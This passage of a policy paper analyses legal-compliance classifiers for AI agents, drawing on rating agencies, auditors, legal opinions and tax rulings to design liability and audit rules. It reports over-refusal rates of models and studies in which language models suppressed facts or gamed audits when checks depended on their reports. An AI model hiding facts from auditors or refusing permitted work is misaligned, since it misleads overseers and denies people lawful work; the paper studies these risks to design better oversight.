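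A provider that earns a fee *f* for each "permitted" answer and pays *L* for each false permit will instead permit an act if *p*, the probability that the permit is false, is below *f*/*L*. If the fee is $1 and the provider pays the full $100,000, its threshold is 0.001%. The acts permitted in the running example carry an average risk of about 0.6%, so this provider would refuse nearly everything. If it earned $1 for either answer, only the fear of losing customers would stop it from refusing every plan. Refusing all 1,000 plans would prevent $500,000 of harm, but operators would lose the $1.7 million they earn by following the classifier.

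A provider that owes nothing for false permits errs instead toward permitting too much. If operators pay it for "permitted" answers, it earns a dollar for permitting even an act that is almost certainly forbidden, and only concern for its reputation discourages it from doing so.

Developers can greatly change how a model balances refusing harmless requests against complying with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models on both kinds of request. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless requests. The model that refused the fewest harmless requests complied with 29.71% of the harmful ones, while another refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.30% of the harmful ones. The balance stayed similar across generations of the same model family, which suggests that it depends largely on how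 the developer trains the model. The requests concerned offensive or dangerous content, not legal rules, and most of the models were small.

A model that refuses many requests can still be unsafe. The model that refused 40.70% of harmless requests still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while another model had rates below 1% for both errors. But according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models trained to reject more harmful requests may also reject harmless ones that resemble them, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process.

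Customers can also push models toward approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. The study concerned personal conflicts, and an AI agent has no feelings to flatter, but a manager who chooses the classifier may still prefer one that approves the manager's plans.

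### Errors that leave no victim

In the running example, the 5 false permits cause $500,000 of harm, while the 36 false prohibitions cost operators $72,000, so a provider is right to care more about false permits. But it may ignore false prohibitions entirely, because they leave no victim who could sue.

Suppose the provider makes the classifier stricter, so that false permits fall from 5 to 4 and false prohibitions rise from 36 to 100. This prevents $100,000 of harm but costs operators another $128,000 in lost profit. Someone who counted only lawsuits would see the drop in harm and miss the lost profit.

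A provider that learns from its mistakes has the same blind spot. Learning theorists call the problem apple tasting, because someone who throws an apple away never finds out whether it was good. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) gives hiring as a practical example, because a company sees only how the people it hires perform.

*Apple Tasting* (2023) describes an early mathematical result by Helmbold and colleagues. Suppose a learner that is always given the right answer makes at most *M*₊ false permits and *M*₋ false prohibitions in *T* rounds. A version that is given the right answer only after permitting can be designed to make at most *M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋) mistakes on average. With 5 false permits, 36 false prohibitions and 1,000 rounds, the limit rises from 41 mistakes to about 384. Nearly all of the increase comes from the false prohibitions. This is a worst-case limit, and a real classifier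 might do far better.

### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with those of Moody's, which already charged issuers. S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did before the change, but afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

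Penalties have not clearly stopped rating agencies from inflating ratings. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls. When the cost of a downgrade to the borrower was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was lower by 26% of the average. The pattern also appeared after a crash in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could hardly hide their bad news. It did not weaken after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings.

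These findings apply well to a classifier that operators choose and pay for, because the customer wants a favorable answer and someone else bears much of the loss if it is wrong. But charging someone else may not remove this bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that an agency paid by investors tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations let investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so some investors wanted inflated ratings too. A safe harbor would similarly make a "permitted" answer valuable to an operator even if it is wrong.

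Liability has also caused credit rating agencies to refuse requests. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, made the agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. Regulations required those ratings for new public bonds backed by assets such as car loans, and Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) reports that issuers briefly could not bring such bonds to market.

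The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gave way within about a day, when its staff said they would not recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. Four months later the agencies were still refusing, and the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended the relief until further notice. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that this undermined Congress, and said a duty of competence for the agencies would be good. The relief was still in place in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to reverse it.

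A classifier provider that suddenly owed $100,000 for each error might withdraw in the same way. The episode is weaker evidence about the long run. The agencies may have been bargaining, and the SEC gave way so quickly that nobody learned whether they would have come back for a higher fee.

### Companies that change auditors

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, and they can replace an auditor who objects. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, estimated that a wish for a better opinion motivated 17% of auditor dismissals in the United States between 1996 and 1998, even though American companies must disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements. Earlier American studies had concluded that opinion shopping was futile, because new auditors' opinions were not generally more favorable than the old ones. Lennox instead estimated what opinion each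 company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to keep its auditor.

DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, studied 1,809 auditor changes. Companies often revise accounting estimates, such as how long their equipment will last. After a change of auditor, a company's yearly chance of choosing a revision that raised its reported profit rose from 2.0% to about 4.5%. Companies that made these revisions were more likely to have to correct their profits downward later. Revisions that lowered profit did not become more common, nor did those forced by outside events. The researchers could not tell whether the new auditors were knowingly lenient or just knew too little about their clients.

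Some opinion shopping seems to correct mistakes. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examined companies that avoided a warning that they might fail by moving to another office of the same audit firm. These companies tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and their reported earnings were afterwards of higher quality than those of companies that shopped unsuccessfully.

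Operators can switch classifiers far more easily than companies can switch auditors, so lenient classifier providers might gain customers faster than lenient auditors do. But a ban on switching would trap operators whose classifier wrongly refuses lawful plans, unless they could appeal to a human reviewer.

### The Office of Legal Counsel

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows. In August 2002 it issued two memos interpreting the federal law against torture. One of them approved specific techniques for a CIA interrogation, including waterboarding. The department's ethics office later found that the two lawyers responsible, John Yoo and Jay Bybee, had committed professional misconduct.

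A senior official, Margolis, overruled this finding in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010), deciding that the two had shown poor judgment but had not broken a clear professional duty. Margolis thought the memo on the general legal standard gave a narrow interpretation of the torture law, overstated the certainty of its conclusions, and often left out opposing arguments.

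The ethics office thought Yoo had wanted to please the CIA. Margolis called it a close question but was not persuaded, partly because witnesses believed that Yoo sincerely held an extreme view of presidential power. If so, a client can get a permissive answer without pressuring an adviser, by picking one who already agrees. An operator or agency could do the same by testing several models and licensing the most permissive.

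In the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, Congress protected the officials who had relied on such advice. FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2000dd-1* gives them a defense if they did not know that an officially approved practice was unlawful and a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is an important factor but not a decisive one. The defense applies to civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions, so detainees can lose their claims. A safe harbor for operators could use the same test of ordinary sense, which denies protection for plainly unlawful acts, without blocking victims' claims.

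The Justice Department also declined to prosecute anyone who had followed the advice in good faith. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* compares the office's opinions to advance pardons and argues that each administration has a reason to respect earlier opinions, because officials would otherwise stop asking for advice.

In 2025 the office wrote a classified opinion on military strikes against boats suspected of carrying drugs. Sources told Reuters that the Justice Department's justification makes the personnel involved immune from prosecution. In September 2026 a federal judge found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its effective law, according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) by the ACLU, one of the groups suing for the opinion's release. Kalmbacher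 (2026) reports in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* that the government was still resisting publication in late November. Outsiders cannot check an opinion's reasoning while it stays secret.

These are two controversial cases, so they do not show how often the office is too lenient. They are most relevant to a classifier that an agency runs for its own staff and agents, where the same government asks the question, answers it and decides whether to prosecute. An agency whose classifier answers questions from outside businesses has less reason to approve everything, and may even prefer to refuse.

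### Remedies

The provider's threshold depends on what it earns and pays. The table uses the running example, where the right threshold is 2%. Under a flat fee, the provider earns the same for either answer.

| Fee and charges | Permits acts with a risk below |
|---|---|
| $1 per permit, no liability | 100% |
| $1 per permit, $100,000 per false permit | 0.001% |
| $1 per permit, $50 per false permit | 2% |
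| Flat fee, $100,000 per false permit, $2,000 per false prohibition | 1.96% |
| Flat fee, $1,000 per false permit, $20 per false prohibition | 1.96% |

A cap on liability can therefore produce the right threshold, but only if it is as low as $50. Five false permits would then cost the provider only $250, so the provider would not spend $100,000 to halve their number. The same cap would be far too low for an act that could do $10 million of harm.

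Charging for both kinds of error works better. The ratio between the two charges sets the threshold, and their size determines how much the provider will spend on accuracy. Halving false permits would save the provider $250,000 under the full charges and $2,500 under the small ones. The full charges would come to $572 per query, which the provider would have to recover through its fee.

False prohibitions are hard to find. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, a 2020 paper on training models, uses a method that accepts a random sample of the items it would otherwise reject, to learn whether rejecting them would have been a mistake. Permitting refused plans at random would be reckless, because 95 of the 131 in the example really are forbidden. But experts can review a plan without anyone carrying it out. If they checked one refusal in 20, at $2,000 per review, the reviews would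 cost about $13 per query. The charge for each false prohibition they found would have to be $40,000, to make up for the 19 in 20 they didn't check.

It is simpler to hold providers liable only for carelessness. A provider that meets the required standard then owes nothing for an honest mistake, so it has less reason to refuse out of fear. The standard must limit false refusals as well as false permits, because a classifier can avoid all false permits by refusing everything. The standard should also be clear in advance. Under the liability rule that frightened the rating agencies, experts could defend themselves by proving they had investigated reasonably, but they could not be sure what a court would consider reasonable.

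Random assignment has the best supporting evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to half of the plants and paid those auditors a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

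Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, and the plants also polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Legality is also harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so checking a classifier's answers would require experts, who sometimes disagree.

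Public funding could pay for a similar pool, which would remove the provider's need to please operators. But the Office of Legal Counsel is publicly funded too, and a government that wants a particular answer can choose who gives it. A publicly funded agency might also still stop giving advice for fear of liability. The body that pays for the classifiers should at least be separate from the bodies that use them or bring cases.

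*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on the other services auditors can sell those companies. These measures would also suit classifier providers.

Published error rates would help regulators and operators only if they covered both false permits and false prohibitions. Providers would compete to refuse more plans if they published only their false permits, and operators who saw only the false prohibitions would pick the most lenient classifier if they could choose. An independent body should measure both rates on the same secret set of plans, since a provider that selects its own test can make either rate look good.

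## Whether agents ask, and whether they describe the act honestly

An accurate classifier prevents harm only if agents consult it and describe their plans truthfully. Operators control both through how they set up their agents, and they will presumably choose a setup based on what they stand to gain or lose.

### What an answer is worth

In *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts*, Shavell (1988) examined when people decide to get advice about a planned act, whether that advice is good for society, and whether it should stay confidential. These questions also apply to classifiers.

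Advice has value only if it might change what someone does. In the running example, the rule forbids 10% of plans, each plan earns its operator $2,000, and each forbidden one costs other people $100,000. An operator that always had to pay for the harm would not act without asking, because damages would average $10,000 per plan, more than the plan earns. If its agent asks and obeys the answer, the operator earns an average of $1,738 per plan and pays $500 in damages, so a query is worth $1,238 to it. The query is worth the same to society, because the operator bears the whole harm.

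The two values differ if operators often escape judgment.

| Forbidden acts that lead to a judgment | Without asking, the operator | Value of a query to the operator | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Refrains | $1,238 | $1,238 |
| 1 in 10 | Acts | $688 | $9,238 |
| 1 in 100 | Acts | $0 | $0 |

In the middle row, asking is worth much more to society than to the operator, because it stops most of the forbidden acts the operator would otherwise commit. In the bottom row, even a free query is worthless, because the operator would go ahead despite a "forbidden" answer. That answer means the plan has a 73% chance of being forbidden, but the operator would expect to pay only about $725 in damages. Asking would just leave a record that the operator knew the risk. The answer would change this operator's decision only if more than about 2.8% of forbidden acts led to a judgment, so a safe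 harbor cannot replace enforcement.

*Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) compares how much legal advice people want with how much is best for society. If the advice correctly predicts liability, people want the right amount under strict liability but too much under negligence.

In a hypothetical example, injuries to a hotel's guests cost an average of $1,000 a day without a lifeguard. A lifeguard costs $300 a day and would cut injury costs to $600 at half of all pools, but only to $900 at the other half. The law requires a lifeguard only at pools where injury costs would fall to $600, and the hotel needs advice to know whether its pool is one of them.

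Under strict liability the hotel pays for every injury, so without advice it would do slightly better to hire nobody. Advice would save the hotel $50 a day on average, and society would save the same. Under negligence the hotel pays only if it lacks a lifeguard that the law requires, so without advice it would always hire one to be safe. Advice would let it skip the lifeguard half the time, which is worth $150 a day to the hotel but only $100 to society. The other $50 is the cost of extra injuries to guests at pools where the law requires no lifeguard.

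This excess matters little if a query costs a cent. More worrying for classifiers, Kaplow and Shavell also found that people want too much advice about the legal system's expected errors under both liability rules. For example, a hotel that learns courts will wrongly clear a harmful data feed can earn $2,000 while its guests lose $100,000. If a "permitted" answer gives full immunity, the classifier's mistakes become errors of this kind, and operators will want to search for them. They have much less reason to search if they still owe compensation after a false permit.

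### Why few taxpayers ask for rulings

Few taxpayers ask the IRS for private letter rulings. Givati found that the IRS issued 5,782 rulings in 1981 but only 1,436 in 2007. That year, taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals inside the IRS. The gap is very large, though the comparison is loose because a ruling could not have prevented every dispute about evidence.

Cost explains only part of it. The standard fee had reached $10,000 by 2007, but rulings were already rare when they were free or cost a few hundred dollars. A ruling usually took at least 90 days, although an official would often indicate the likely answer within 21. Givati therefore looked for strategic reasons not to ask, and identified five:

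1. The IRS audited about 1% of individual returns in 2007, whereas a request guarantees that it will examine the transaction.
2. The IRS audits nearly every large company in some industries, but its auditors still miss doubtful points that a request would reveal.
3. Specialists at the national office write the rulings, while less expert staff in the districts conduct the audits. Taxpayers prefer examiners who make mistakes, because they can keep quiet about favorable ones and appeal the others.
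4. The IRS publishes its rulings and has a duty to treat similar taxpayers alike. A favorable ruling may cost it revenue from many people, so it is more reluctant to issue one than to let a single return pass.
5. A taxpayer who has already completed a deal is more likely to fight a bad decision in court, and the IRS may give way to avoid a damaging precedent.

Givati illustrates the last point with a deal that earns $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, and a court would choose the higher figure 80% of the time, so going to court would leave the taxpayer $32,000 on average. The taxpayer could instead do another deal that earns $40,000 after tax. If the IRS rules in advance that the tax is $80,000, the taxpayer switches to the other deal. But if the first deal is already done, the taxpayer appeals, because accepting the $80,000 tax would leave only $20,000. So the IRS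 can refuse the lower tax without being taken to court only if the taxpayer asks before doing the deal.

Asking the IRS for a ruling also has two advantages. It removes the risk of a penalty, though taxpayers who choose a reasonable reading of an unclear law seldom face one. It also lets the taxpayer threaten to drop the deal, which may persuade the IRS to rule favorably if dropping it would bring in less tax.

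The five drawbacks are plausible, but Givati derived them from incentives and did not measure how much each matters. Advance pricing agreements, which settle how a company prices sales between its own branches in different countries, offer a partial test. The IRS keeps them secret, so they set no precedent, yet companies still rarely use them. But they cost $50,000 and took a median of 28 months in 2006, so it is unclear which obstacle was decisive.

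### Which reasons survive when asking is nearly free

A classifier removes the fee and the wait, but asking still carries a risk of inspection and detection if the enforcer can read the queries. The classifier's expertise can also deter operators. One that suspects its plan is unlawful may prefer to face an overworked investigator rather than ask a classifier that catches 95% of forbidden plans. However, a safe harbor is not meant to attract that operator.

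Approving one plan in effect approves every plan with the same description, even though an unpublished answer sets no formal precedent. This gives a cautious agency a reason to make its classifier strict.

An agency could set its classifier to refuse every doubtful plan, knowing that most agents will obey and that no court will review the refusals. Human taxpayers sometimes argue with an adverse ruling, but operators may program their agents never to act after a "forbidden" answer. An appeal to a human reviewer helps only if the operator can then challenge the reviewer's decision in court without first carrying out the plan.

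Relief from penalties under a safe harbor could be worth much more to a hotel facing tripled damages than to a taxpayer whose reasonable mistake would go unpunished anyway. The threat to drop the plan is worth less than it is in tax, because an agency that enforces a pricing rule does not collect revenue from the hotel's plan.

Operators will probably ask most when a wrong guess would be very expensive. Givati notes that 123 of the 2007 rulings concerned private foundations or companies splitting off part of their business, where a mistake can trigger heavy taxes. A legislature could also push operators to ask by treating a failure to ask as carelessness, a charge that would be hard to dispute if a query costs a cent. But a hotel could then no longer protect a trade secret by not querying the classifier, so it would matter more who can read its queries.

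### Keeping queries sealed

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that human regulators should not read queries, except perhaps in a later dispute. This would largely remove the first two drawbacks. If asking alerts nobody, it does not make an investigation more likely.

The exception for disputes does very little harm to an operator that obeys the classifier. If a hotel gets a "forbidden" answer and drops its plan, there is nothing to dispute. The record mainly harms an operator that went ahead after a refusal. Keeping the record sealed even in disputes would protect that operator, and it would also stop an honest one from proving what its agent had asked.

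The weak point is who decides that a dispute exists. If an agency could open the queries just by announcing an investigation, the seal would give little protection. A better rule would require the agency to show a judge evidence from another source first, and would then open only the queries about the plan in question. The rule should be in a statute, because American courts rarely hold an agency to an informal promise.

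The seal should also cover the agency's software. If it only barred human regulators from reading the queries, an enforcement model could still search them all for targets and pass a list of names to investigators. For the same reason, the agency should not learn which operators received "forbidden" answers. The IRS does the opposite with rulings. Taxpayers who expect an adverse ruling can withdraw the request, but the IRS tells its examiners what the ruling would probably have been. About 320 taxpayers a year withdrew requests this way between 2002 and 2006.

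If queries were completely sealed, nobody could check whether the descriptions were true. One compromise is to open a small random sample, such as 2% of queries, to reviewers who do not work for the enforcers and who report only false descriptions. Asking would then raise an operator's chance of inspection by about two percentage points, instead of making it certain. Whether 2% is enough to keep descriptions honest depends on the penalty for false ones.

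### When lying pays

Suppose a hotel knows that its plan is forbidden and that a false description would get the answer "permitted". Let *G* be its gain from the plan, *d* the chance that someone discovers the lie, and *L* the penalty, on top of losing the gain. If it lies, it can expect (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*. If it tells the truth, it drops the plan and earns nothing. Lying therefore does not pay if

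*d*(*G* + *L*) ≥ *G*.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) adds a term to this condition for the costs of writing a false and a true report. The paper prints the two costs with their signs reversed, but this makes no difference if the costs are equal.

If a lie would gain the hotel $2,000 and has a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty must be at least $98,000 to deter it. The minimum falls to $18,000 at a 10% chance and $2,000 at 50%. Losing a safe harbor that would have covered $100,000 of harm is therefore barely enough to deter the lie at 2%. If the hotel could keep the $2,000 after being caught, the minimum at 2% would rise to $100,000, the same as the loss, and the hotel would have no financial reason to prefer the truth.

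Penalties on top of compensation deter lying much better than compensation alone. In the earlier hotel example, a caught liar would pay $350,000, so lying would become unprofitable once the chance of discovery reached about 0.6%. Audits would not have to provide all of that chance, since victims, rivals and former employees also expose lies.

Bańka and Chudziak tested their approach with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. About half of the deals were lawful but close to the risk limits. When the trader submitted only the deal, the risk manager approved at most about 9% of these borderline cases. When the trader added a few claims that could be checked, such as whether the risk was within the limit, the risk manager approved more than 96% of them. A classifier could similarly require yes-or-no statements about a plan, such as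 whether every figure in a feed is public. This might reduce false prohibitions and would give auditors something definite to check.

The experiment is weak evidence about lying. With audits of 30% of proposals, unlawful deals made up 0.2% of approvals in the basic setting and 0.4% when the trader had more to gain and less to lose from lying. But the condition fails in both settings, so a trader that cared only about its payoff should have lied. GPT-4.1 may have been reluctant to lie, or the risk manager's other rules may have stopped the bad deals. The audits also compared each claim with a known true answer, which auditors of a real business plan would not have.

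### Which descriptions to check

An auditor with little time would look at descriptions that mention something suspicious, such as confidential data. Agents could then learn to leave such details out.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the question influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. An auditor tests some of these ratings by changing one part at a time, usually in three trials, and checking whether the answer changes. The model loses points according to the square of the difference between its rating and the result.

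Honest reports lose points too, because three trials give only a rough estimate. If a part changes the answer half the time, an honest report of 0.5 loses about 0.08 points on average whenever the auditor checks it. If the auditor mostly checks the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid this loss by reporting 0. If the chance of a check does not depend on the report, the honest report is best.

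Zhang and colleagues calculated what a perfectly self-interested agent would do in 4,000 cases. The agent reported 36.9% of the influential parts as zero when audits depended on its reports, but was always truthful when audits were independent of them. Making a tenth of the audits independent was enough to make about 98% of its reports truthful. A bonus for reporting more parts led the agent to exaggerate parts that had no influence.

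Five commercial language models then chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always suppressed the facts if audits depended on what they reported, and almost always told the truth if audits were independent. Their instructions told them to pick the highest expected reward, so this mainly shows that they could find the largest number. Without the listed rewards, they adapted much less. In repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, the models suppressed more when audits depended on their reports, and the difference was clearer in the two strongest models. An agent that gets feedback on which descriptions trigger audits might therefore learn to leave facts out even if nobody told it to.

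Reserving one-tenth of the checks for random selection would be too little for the hotel. In the study, hiding a fact saved the model only a small loss from imprecise checks, whereas a false description can earn the hotel $2,000. Suppose auditors can check 20 of every 1,000 queries. If they choose 18 for suspicious words and 2 at random, a hotel that leaves out those words faces a 0.2% chance of a check. The penalty would then have to be at least $998,000 to remove the expected gain from lying.

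Audits can still depend on what an agent reports if they target statements that benefit the operator. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies programs that pay people according to what they claim, such as welfare benefits. Its best audit rules skip the lowest-paying claims and check some of the higher ones. Claimants can avoid a check only by claiming less, so they gain nothing by hiding the truth. The equivalent for a classifier is to check only descriptions that received a "permitted" answer. In the running example, spreading twenty audits over the 869 permitted plans would give each plan a 2.3% chance of a check, which lowers the minimum penalty to about $85,000.

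Auditors should select permitted plans at random, or by signs the operator cannot control, such as customers' complaints. They also need to check every important statement in the selected plans. If they verify only the source of a feed's data, an operator can lie about the data's age or intended use.

### More checks or harsher penalties

A 2% chance of a $98,000 penalty and a 20% chance of an $8,000 penalty cancel the same gain from lying. Das and colleagues proved that in their model a higher penalty can never make the best result worse, because the auditor can check less often. They also found that audit rates fixed in advance can do as well as rates that adjust to the overall mix of claims, if penalties rise no faster proportionally than payments. A provider could therefore publish its rates and keep to them.

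But the first result depends on audits that never accuse an honest person. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) drops this assumption. It models a firm, such as a lender, that chooses both how to score applicants and how often to check their claims. Total welfare is highest when checks are just frequent enough to deter lying, because further checks only produce more false accusations. If the expected penalty is far above what deterrence requires, honest applicants leave too. For example, if an audit accused an honest operator one-tenth as often as a liar, honest operators would stop asking once the expected penalty was more than ten times what deterrence required.

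Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also found that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties. An enforcement agency may have the same bias as the firm.

More audits are not always worth the cost, however. Suppose each audit costs $2,000 and 1% of the honest operators audited are wrongly accused. Auditing 2% of permitted plans would cost $40,000 per 1,000 plans, and an honest operator would wrongly face a $98,000 penalty about once in 5,000 plans. Raising the rate to 20% would cut the penalty to $8,000, but it would cost $400,000 per 1,000 plans and increase the wrongful penalties to about 10 in 5,000 plans. An extra $360,000 per 1,000 plans seems too much to spend on reducing the penalty for such a rare mistake. A fair appeal before anyone pays would probably help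 honest operators more.

The penalty should be somewhat above the break-even point. Das and colleagues assume that people who would do equally well by lying or telling the truth may all choose whichever is worse for the auditor. In their example, an honest low claim is worth 1, a high claim is worth 2, and a caught liar loses 4. If the auditor checks exactly 25% of high claims, a false one is worth 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average, the same as an honest low claim, so everyone with a low claim might lie. The auditor's payoff would then be 0.25, compared with almost 1.88 if it checked slightly more than 25%. A $98,000 penalty at a 2% audit rate is also a break-even point, so it leaves no margin for an operator that underestimates the chance of being caught.

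Making honesty more rewarding can reduce the penalty needed to deter dishonesty. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's examples, an applicant can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by faking assets, which costs 0.2 plus a further 2 if the applicant is caught instead of accepted. If the chance of detection is 5%, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, the expected cost rises to 1, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

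The hotel's honest option might be a lawful data feed earning $1,500. At a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty needed to deter a lie would then fall from $98,000 to $23,000. A classifier could help by explaining which fact made a plan forbidden, so the agent can look for a lawful alternative. A dishonest agent could use the same explanation to learn which fact to hide, so later queries about the plan should still go to a human reviewer.

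These results come from mathematical models, with some simulations but no data from real audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that each person meets the auditor once and knows the audit rates. A firm whose agent asks thousands of questions might learn how the auditors work, but it would also have more to lose if they caught it.

### Operators that cannot pay

Das and colleagues assume that the penalty for a false claim is at least as large as the payment. No fine can meet this condition if the operator is a newly created company with no money.

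Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, address limits on punishment through the example of a home exam. Students report their own scores, and a teacher can retest some of them in class. The teacher wants honesty to be every student's best choice, never wants to punish a student who told the truth, and cannot lower a grade below a fixed limit. If retests are perfectly accurate, the best method gives a minimum grade *m* without a check to everyone who reports *m* or less. A student who reports a higher score *t* faces a retest with probability

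(*t* − *m*) / (*t* + *x*),

where *x* is how far below zero the teacher can push a cheater's grade. A student who lies can then expect exactly *m*. If *m* is 0.5 and a student reports 0.9, the teacher must retest 44% of the time if the worst possible grade is zero, but only 21% of the time if it is −1.

The same formula gives the audit rate for the hotel, where *t* is now the $2,000 gain from lying, *m* is what the hotel could earn honestly, and *x* is the most it can pay.

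| The most the operator can pay | Audit rate with no honest alternative | Audit rate with a $1,500 honest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| $98,000 | 2% | 0.5% |
| $15,000 | 12% | 3% |
| $2,000 | 50% | 12.5% |
| $0 | 100% | 25% |

The small firm from the earlier section, which has $15,000, would need six times as many audits as a firm with $98,000. At $2,000 per audit, this would raise the cost per plan from $40 to about $235. An operator with no money and no honest alternative would need an audit of every plan, and the audit would have to take away the operator's whole gain. These figures are minimums because the formula assumes perfect audits. Meir and colleagues also designed methods for imperfect audits, but could not show that these methods used as few audits as possible.

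Compulsory insurance helps when an operator cannot pay for honest mistakes, but it does not deter lying if the insurer also pays the penalty for lies. A fund could still compensate the victims, but the operator needs to risk something of its own. It could deposit money before using the classifier and get it back after a few years if no one had found a false description. Few small firms could afford to deposit $98,000, though a smaller deposit with more frequent audits might work.

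A provider could also ban operators that lie, which costs nothing to collect and can hurt an operator that has no savings. If each query is worth $1,238, as in the running example, losing access for the next 80 plans would cost about $99,000, slightly more than the penalty needed at a 2% audit rate. The ban would have to cover every provider and follow the firm's owners, or they could switch providers or start a new company. It would also do little to deter an operator that planned to use the classifier only once, so new operators should face more audits until they have built a record.
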